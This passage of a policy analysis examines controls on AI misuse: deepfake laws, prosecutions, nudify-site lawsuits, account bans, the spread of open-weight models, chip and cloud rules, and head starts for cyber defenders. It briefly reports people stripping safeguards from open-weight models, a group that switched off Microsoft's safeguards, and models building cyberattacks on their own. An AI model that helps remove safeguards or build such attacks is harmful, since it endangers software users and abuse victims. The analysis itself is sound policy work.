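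The Korean law also created new offences, such as merely watching a fake of an adult, so some cases after October 2024 have no counterpart in the earlier figures. The sharp jump in cases between 2023 and 2024 coincided with the scandal and the crackdown, which suggests that more reporting and policing explain much of it. But image tools also became easier to use in those years, and the true number of offences may well have risen too. The police figures aren't enough to tell whether the law deterred anybody.

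Ignorance of the law does not seem to explain the continuing offences well. In a government survey of middle and high school pupils in late 2024, about nine in ten recognised sexual deepfakes as a crime, and more than half thought that people made them for fun. That weakens the case for relying on warnings alone, at least in a country where the scandal had just received heavy news coverage. Regular school surveys of victims, like those that could test blocks, would measure the law's effect better than arrest figures do.

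Australia's figures need the same caution. The regulator, eSafety, said in September 2025 that reports from people under 18 of altered intimate images had more than doubled in 18 months. It thought that most cases still went unreported, which is plausible, so a successful campaign to encourage reporting would push the figure up.

### British and American prosecutions

Creating an intimate picture of an adult without consent, or asking somebody else to create one, has been an offence in Britain since February 2026, even if nobody publishes the picture. The offence of possessing a tool that generates child abuse images is not yet in force. There are no figures that could show whether either offence has had an effect.

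Older laws had already led to convictions. In October 2024 a British court sentenced Hugh Nelson to 18 years in prison for offences that included using AI software to turn ordinary photographs of children into abuse images, some of which he made to order. An undercover police officer had met him in an online chat room.

In the United States, police arrested Steven Anderegg of Wisconsin in 2024 on charges of making thousands of abuse images with Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image model. Prosecutors said he had sent some of them to a 15-year-old boy on Instagram, which reported the account. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed one charge, possessing obscene images of children who don't exist, because constitutional law protects the possession of obscene material at home. The government appealed the dismissal, and the charges of making the images and sending them to a child remained.

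In both cases, investigators found the suspect through contact with other people, which supports the argument that private use doesn't hide the whole crime. Someone who never shared the images would have been much harder to find, and in the United States a charge for possession alone may fail.

### Lawsuits and closed accounts

Civil suits have removed some nudify sites. San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 sites in August 2024. By mid-2025, ten had closed or stopped serving California, and one company had agreed to pay $100,000. But worldwide traffic to ten leading sites was 4% higher in October 2025 than six months before. Visits to the well-known site ClothOff had more than doubled from their average of the previous winter and spring.

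Indicator's *Exposing nudifier and undress apps* notes two other suits, one by Meta against a company behind a network of nudify tools and one against ClothOff. Meta sued in June 2025, and the thousands of advertisements that Indicator counted ran on Meta's platforms after that, so suing one advertiser evidently did not keep the others out.

In December 2024 Microsoft filed a civil suit against a group that had used customers' stolen credentials to get into its AI service, switched off safeguards and sold access to others, who made harmful images. A court let Microsoft seize a website central to the scheme, and in February 2025 the company named four of the people involved, who were in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. The court order took effect even though most of the defendants were abroad, but this depended on the group needing Microsoft's servers.

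AI companies act much more often by closing accounts. OpenAI said in October 2025 that since February 2024 it had disrupted more than 40 networks that broke its rules. A month later Anthropic reported banning accounts that it concluded a Chinese state-sponsored group had used in attacks on about 30 organisations. Companies can close accounts across borders without going to court, and can use the evidence they gather to warn victims and describe the attackers' methods to others.

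AI companies can count the accounts they close, but they can't easily tell whether a banned group has returned under false names or moved to an open-weight model.

The table sets out the main cases and the gaps in what anybody has measured.

| Case | Control | Measured | Not measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Itai Tech in Australia and Britain, 2025 | Warning, fine, threat of larger penalties | Visits before withdrawal | Where users went; number of victims |
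| Three more services in Australia, 2026 | Order to add age checks | Visits before withdrawal | The same |
| MrDeepfakes and the TAKE IT DOWN Act, 2025 | Loss of a supplier; new user offence | Posts on three other sites | Total number of pictures; effect of the duty to remove them |
| EU ban on nudify tools, December 2026 | Ban on supply | Access on the first day; visits in October | Any later effect |
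| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Block, then negotiation | Programmers' output; searches for VPNs | Misuse |
| ChatGPT in China and other countries | Refusal of service; state blocking | Signs of use in scientific papers | Use without the restriction; use by the general public |
| DeepSeek in South Korea, 2025 | Pause in new downloads | Changes to privacy terms | Moves to other chatbots |
| Grok, January 2026 | National blocks and investigations | Images before the change; spot tests after it | Separate effect of each country's action |
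| South Korea's law on viewers, 2024 | User offence and police crackdown | Recorded cases and arrests | Number of offences |
| Account bans by AI companies | Closing accounts | Accounts and networks closed | What the users did next |

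## Can the spread of open weights be slowed, and is slowing it enough?

Closing the site that hosts a model does not remove the copies people have already downloaded. Anyone with a copy can also train it further, which may make it better at a particular job or remove the safeguards that the developer built in.

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* sorts users into four groups, from ordinary people who run a model unchanged to organisations with as much expertise and computing power as a developer. Ordinary users don't need the skill to remove a model's safeguards, because once one person or team has removed them and published the altered version, anyone can download it. Casper and colleagues report that people have altered thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards, and that altered image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic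 child abuse images. They also report that OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b is downloaded more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, so OpenAI could not recall it if somebody found a serious problem.

Supporters and critics of supply-side controls disagree about whether a state can slow the spread of open weights, and whether a delay does enough good to justify the burden on lawful users.

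### What a home computer can run

To run a model at a useful speed, a computer has to keep all its parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) in fast memory. The amount it needs is:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers often store each parameter in 16 bits. People who run models at home usually round the numbers to about 4 bits, which makes the model slightly worse but cuts the memory it needs by three-quarters. At 4 bits, a model with 30 billion parameters needs 15 GB. The best home graphics cards have 24 or 32 GB, which leaves room for the text the model is working on. A model with a trillion parameters needs 500 GB, far more than a household computer has.

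The table applies the formula to four open-weight models. The size of Google's Gemma 4 comes from a list by the research group Epoch AI. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, gives the size of Amazon's Ergo, and *Sovereign by necessity* gives the size of Kimi K3.

| Model | Parameters | Memory at 4 bits | What can run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | 15.5 GB | One good home graphics card |
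| gpt-oss-120b | About 120 billion | 60 GB | Several home cards or a workstation |
| Ergo | 1.1 trillion | 550 GB | A server with eight data-centre chips |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | Two or three such servers |

Anyone who wants to use Ergo or Kimi K3 at normal speed therefore usually has to rent computers. A very large model can be loaded into a workstation's ordinary memory, but the model then answers slowly.

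Smaller models soon catch up with larger ones. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, has about a trillion parameters and scores 144.94 on Epoch AI's index, which combines the results of many tests. In February 2026 Alibaba released Qwen 3.5 Flash, a hosted version of a model with 35 billion parameters, which scores 144.88. In five months, the memory needed to run a model with that score, at 4 bits per parameter, fell from 500 GB to 17.5 GB. Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic's largest model in August 2025, scores 144.73. The margins of error are several points wide, so the three models are only roughly equal. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* had already reported in August 2025 that models small enough for home graphics cards matched the most capable models from a year earlier or less.

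### How far open models trail closed ones

Raschka measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones on December 3, 2026, with an index that puts models from different years on one scale. The method takes an open-weight model's score and finds the day a publicly available closed model first reached it. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind.

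This kind of lag grows by one day each day until someone publishes a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4.

Other measurements give somewhat longer lags. Epoch AI found an average of four months for the first part of 2026. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and favours open models, puts the lag at 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can finish. That length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so they can handle tasks 2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5), or about 1.74, times as long as open models can.

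In July 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compared the hacking abilities of open-weight and closed models. On 70 short tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, it got about as far as a closed model from nearly seven months earlier. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI, examined GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3.

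Most of these tests are public, so a developer can train a model to do well on them. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on nine public and eight private tests and found that open models had a longer lag on the private ones.

| Estimate | What it measures | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | 3 months (6 for the best American model) |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
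| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4–6 months |
| The same | Private tests | 8–10 months |

AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months on hacking through most of 2025, so the gap there seems to be narrowing. A lag of a few months can still hide a large difference on the hardest tasks. According to *Sovereign by necessity*, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3 in July 2026 on 41 real flaws in browser software. It never managed to run code of its choosing on the target, whereas the best closed models did so on an average of 20 flaws. But this difference protected people only briefly, because Z.ai released GLM-5.3 the next month. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues,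 2026) reports that Anthropic researchers found the model could build complete attacks by itself.

### Taking models off the hubs

In May 2025 Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models, banned models made to generate images of real people, after pressure from payment companies. Many of these were small add-on files that let a general image model reproduce one person's face. Two months later 404 Media reported that users had copied more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face.

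The ban closed a large public catalogue but couldn't remove copies people had already saved. It may still have put off people who would have browsed Civitai but wouldn't search elsewhere, as wide blocks put off some film pirates. Nobody seems to have compared how many pictures people made with these models before and after the ban, so its effect on victims is unknown.

Hubs get little help from developers' own rules. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Only 21% came with a policy against harmful uses, and 61% had standard open-source licences, which allow use for almost any purpose. When somebody publishes a harmful version of such a model, the developer often can't point to a broken licence term, so the hub has to rely on its own rules or the law.

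Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox*, so its staff can't test each one. But a hub could act quickly on complaints and search for models whose descriptions advertise abuse. People who share such models want others to find them, so they are easier for the hub to find too.

### Cloud customers and chips

Few people own a server with eight data-centre chips, so a state can also try to control who rents one. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring American cloud companies to check the identity of foreign customers and report those who train very capable models. Identity checks help the police after a crime and may deter somebody who doesn't want to leave a name, but a criminal can use a stolen identity or a front company. The reporting duty would apply to training, but somebody can misuse Kimi K3 just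 by running it.

Customers can also rent chips abroad. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites research that found public cloud sites with suitable chips in 30 countries. The United States and China together had 49 of the sites, and the rest of the world had 52. The United States could regulate some of the foreign sites through the American companies that run them, but it would need other governments' help with the rest.

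Checks on cloud customers also can no longer restrict an ability once a model small enough to run at home has it. If the best open models trail closed models by four months, and models that run at home trail closed models by up to a year, these checks can restrict a new ability for up to about eight months after it first appears in an open model.

Chip controls work earlier, by slowing the companies that train the models. Chinese developers had been renting advanced chips outside China. Since November 19, 2026, the United States has required a licence for such chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026).

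Moonshot expects that losing all its overseas computing power could double the time between its releases, which allows a rough estimate of the rule's effect. If each of its models is three months behind on release and the next one comes six months later, the lag rises from three months to nine and averages six. If the next model takes a year instead, the lag rises from three months to fifteen and averages nine. The rule would then add three months to the average lag, provided that no other developer published a better model in the meantime.

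If Chinese models were banned, other developers would probably still release open models. On December 3, Ergo was 84 days further behind than Kimi K3.1 Pro, so even a perfect ban on Chinese models would have set back American users of open models by less than three months. Some chips will also get past export controls. *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes an American case against a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025.

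*Sovereign by necessity* compares open weights with encryption software, whose export the United States restricted in the 1990s. The restrictions failed because the knowledge spread through academic papers and free software, and the government had dropped most of the restrictions by 2000. The comparison works well for a model that is already public but less well before release, because any competent programmer could write encryption software from a published paper, while only a few companies can train a model near the frontier.

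A company can also publish a model that lacks a particular ability. Casper and colleagues report that omitting whole scientific fields, such as the biology relevant to weapons, from the training data has produced limits that are hard to undo. But results vary with the method, and one attempt on gpt-oss didn't work. This is a poor way to limit hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

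### When a partial cut is enough

A control that cuts the number of fake nude pictures by 30% would spare many people, even if the other 70% continued. The benefit is less obvious for a harm that a single person could cause, such as an epidemic. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000 casual users and 10 determined ones have a model, and that a control stops 90% of the casual users but only 10% of the determined ones. Each casual user makes 3 fake nude pictures a year and each determined user makes 50. The annual chance of causing a mass-casualty attack is one in a million for a casual user and one in a thousand for a determined user.

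| | Before | After | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| People using the model | 1,010 | 109 | 89% |
| Fake nude pictures a year | 3,500 | 750 | 79% |
| Expected mass-casualty attacks a year | 0.011 | 0.0091 | 17% |

The same control removes most of the pictures but less than a fifth of the risk of an attack, because nearly all of that risk comes from the ten people it hardly affects. A government that judged the control by the number of users it stopped would greatly overestimate its success against attacks.

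Partial controls can be useful against catastrophes, although critics sometimes conclude otherwise because one determined user may be enough to cause one. If an attack in the example would kill 100,000 people, the control prevents 190 expected deaths a year, which could justify a great deal of inconvenience. But 910 expected deaths a year remain, so the government would need other protection as well.

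The risk also builds up with each release. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* warns that small increases in risk can add up to a large one even when every release looks acceptable by itself. If each of ten models adds a 0.2% yearly chance of an attack, the total is about 2% a year. Deleting the newest model from the hubs would leave the other nine in use.

### Buying time for defences

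Many security researchers expect dangerous abilities to spread eventually and want to use the time before then to make people less vulnerable. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as a short period in which defenders can prepare.

Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start in April 2026 by releasing Claude Mythos Preview only to those it trusted. It says the model was the first that could build sophisticated attacks by itself. The defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which has some of the same abilities, followed four months later. Fasano and colleagues think its weak safeguards greatly help attackers, though they work for Anthropic, which benefits if governments distrust open models. Barry estimates that GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind the best closed models, so the defenders' head start may have been longer than four months.

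A head start protects only those who finish their preparations in time. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models a developer that gives selected defenders a model first and publishes it later. A defender benefits only if its protection is working before attackers find an equivalent model and before the public release. If the chance of finishing is the same each day for defenders, and the chance of finding an equivalent is the same each day for attackers, the probability that a defender finishes in time is:

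μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ) × τ))

Here τ is the length of the head start in years, μ is 1 divided by the average number of years the defender needs, and λ is 1 divided by the average number of years attackers need to find an equivalent. Commey's illustrative value for λ is 0.95, which means attackers need just over a year on average. With a head start of five months, a software company that needs three months on average (μ = 4) has a 71% chance of finishing in time, while a hospital that needs a year (μ = 1) has a 29% chance. Doubling the head start to ten months raises the hospital's chance to only 41%, so helping hospitals update faster may do more good than a longer delay.

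Finding a flaw doesn't protect users until the corrected software reaches their computers. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested the risk of this delay on Firefox. Mozilla publishes the code that fixes a flaw before users get the updated browser, and GLM-5.3 worked out the flaw from the fix. It built working attacks on six releases of Firefox for about $1,000 each. Loading a web page was enough to let the attacker read a user's files and steal passwords. Software makers could use the months before such models spread to deliver fixes sooner after publishing them.

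Published weights also help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes both sides. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the July break-in, and its head, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, calls that overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't. They may both be right about different defenders, since Hugging Face had engineers who could run a very large model during an emergency and most hospitals don't have such staff.

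Even slow organisations can use a delay to improve their defences. According to *Sovereign by necessity*, the AI-assisted attacks observed so far have mostly exploited familiar weaknesses, such as outdated software and unchanged passwords. Fixing these protects against attackers whichever model they use. In biology, companies that make DNA to order can check each order for dangerous sequences, which would stop some attackers whatever they had learned from a model. There is no comparable defence against fake nude pictures, because anyone with an ordinary photograph can make one. Delay helps there mainly by sparing the people whom users would have targeted in the meantime.

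### Does restriction push the problem out of sight?

*The Open-Weight Paradox*, by Vinicius Santana Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting open models without offering an alternative can reduce oversight more than it reduces risk. Gomes expects people to turn to unapproved tools, foreign cloud services or suppliers outside Western rules. Poorer countries would suffer most, because few of them can train their own models, and open weights let them adapt existing ones.

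Gomes thinks governments could monitor more users if they offered subsidised access to monitored cloud services alongside any restriction. He prefers to let the weights circulate and put the controls in the chips, which could record large training jobs or limit what unapproved software can do. He acknowledges that older chips will stay in use and that such monitoring threatens civil liberties. The older chips are the bigger problem for preventing crime, because a graphics card bought today could run a model for years without these controls.

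The argument that restrictions reduce oversight by pushing users to worse-governed models is strongest for lawful users. A company that loses a model it relies on will look for another, and may choose a worse-governed one. Restrictions can't much reduce oversight of people who already run a model at home, because nobody was watching them. The smuggling case shows that some buyers evaded the rules, but to settle the matter a government also needs to know how many gave up.

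Commey's model helps to separate these groups. It assumes that well-equipped attackers need just over a year on average to find an equivalent of a restricted model, and that ordinary defenders need nearly a year and a half. Publishing the model gives each group an advantage over restriction, which after t years is:

added ability = usefulness of the model × e^(−λ × t)

In this formula, λ is the rate at which a group finds an equivalent model on its own. After one year, publication still adds 39% of the model's usefulness for the well-equipped attackers, who would often have found an equivalent by then, and 50% for the defenders. Casual misusers gain nearly all of the model's usefulness because they have almost no other way to get such a model.

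On these assumptions, restriction holds back casual misusers most, defenders less, and the most capable attackers least. It can therefore do a lot of good where casual misusers cause most of the harm, at least until a developer it doesn't bind publishes an equivalent AI model. Commey also counts irreversibility as a separate drawback of release. Each policy in Commey's model, from controlled access to release with few restrictions, comes out best under some assumptions, and the results depend heavily on which values Commey considers plausible. The model can't be used to choose a policy until somebody measures those values.
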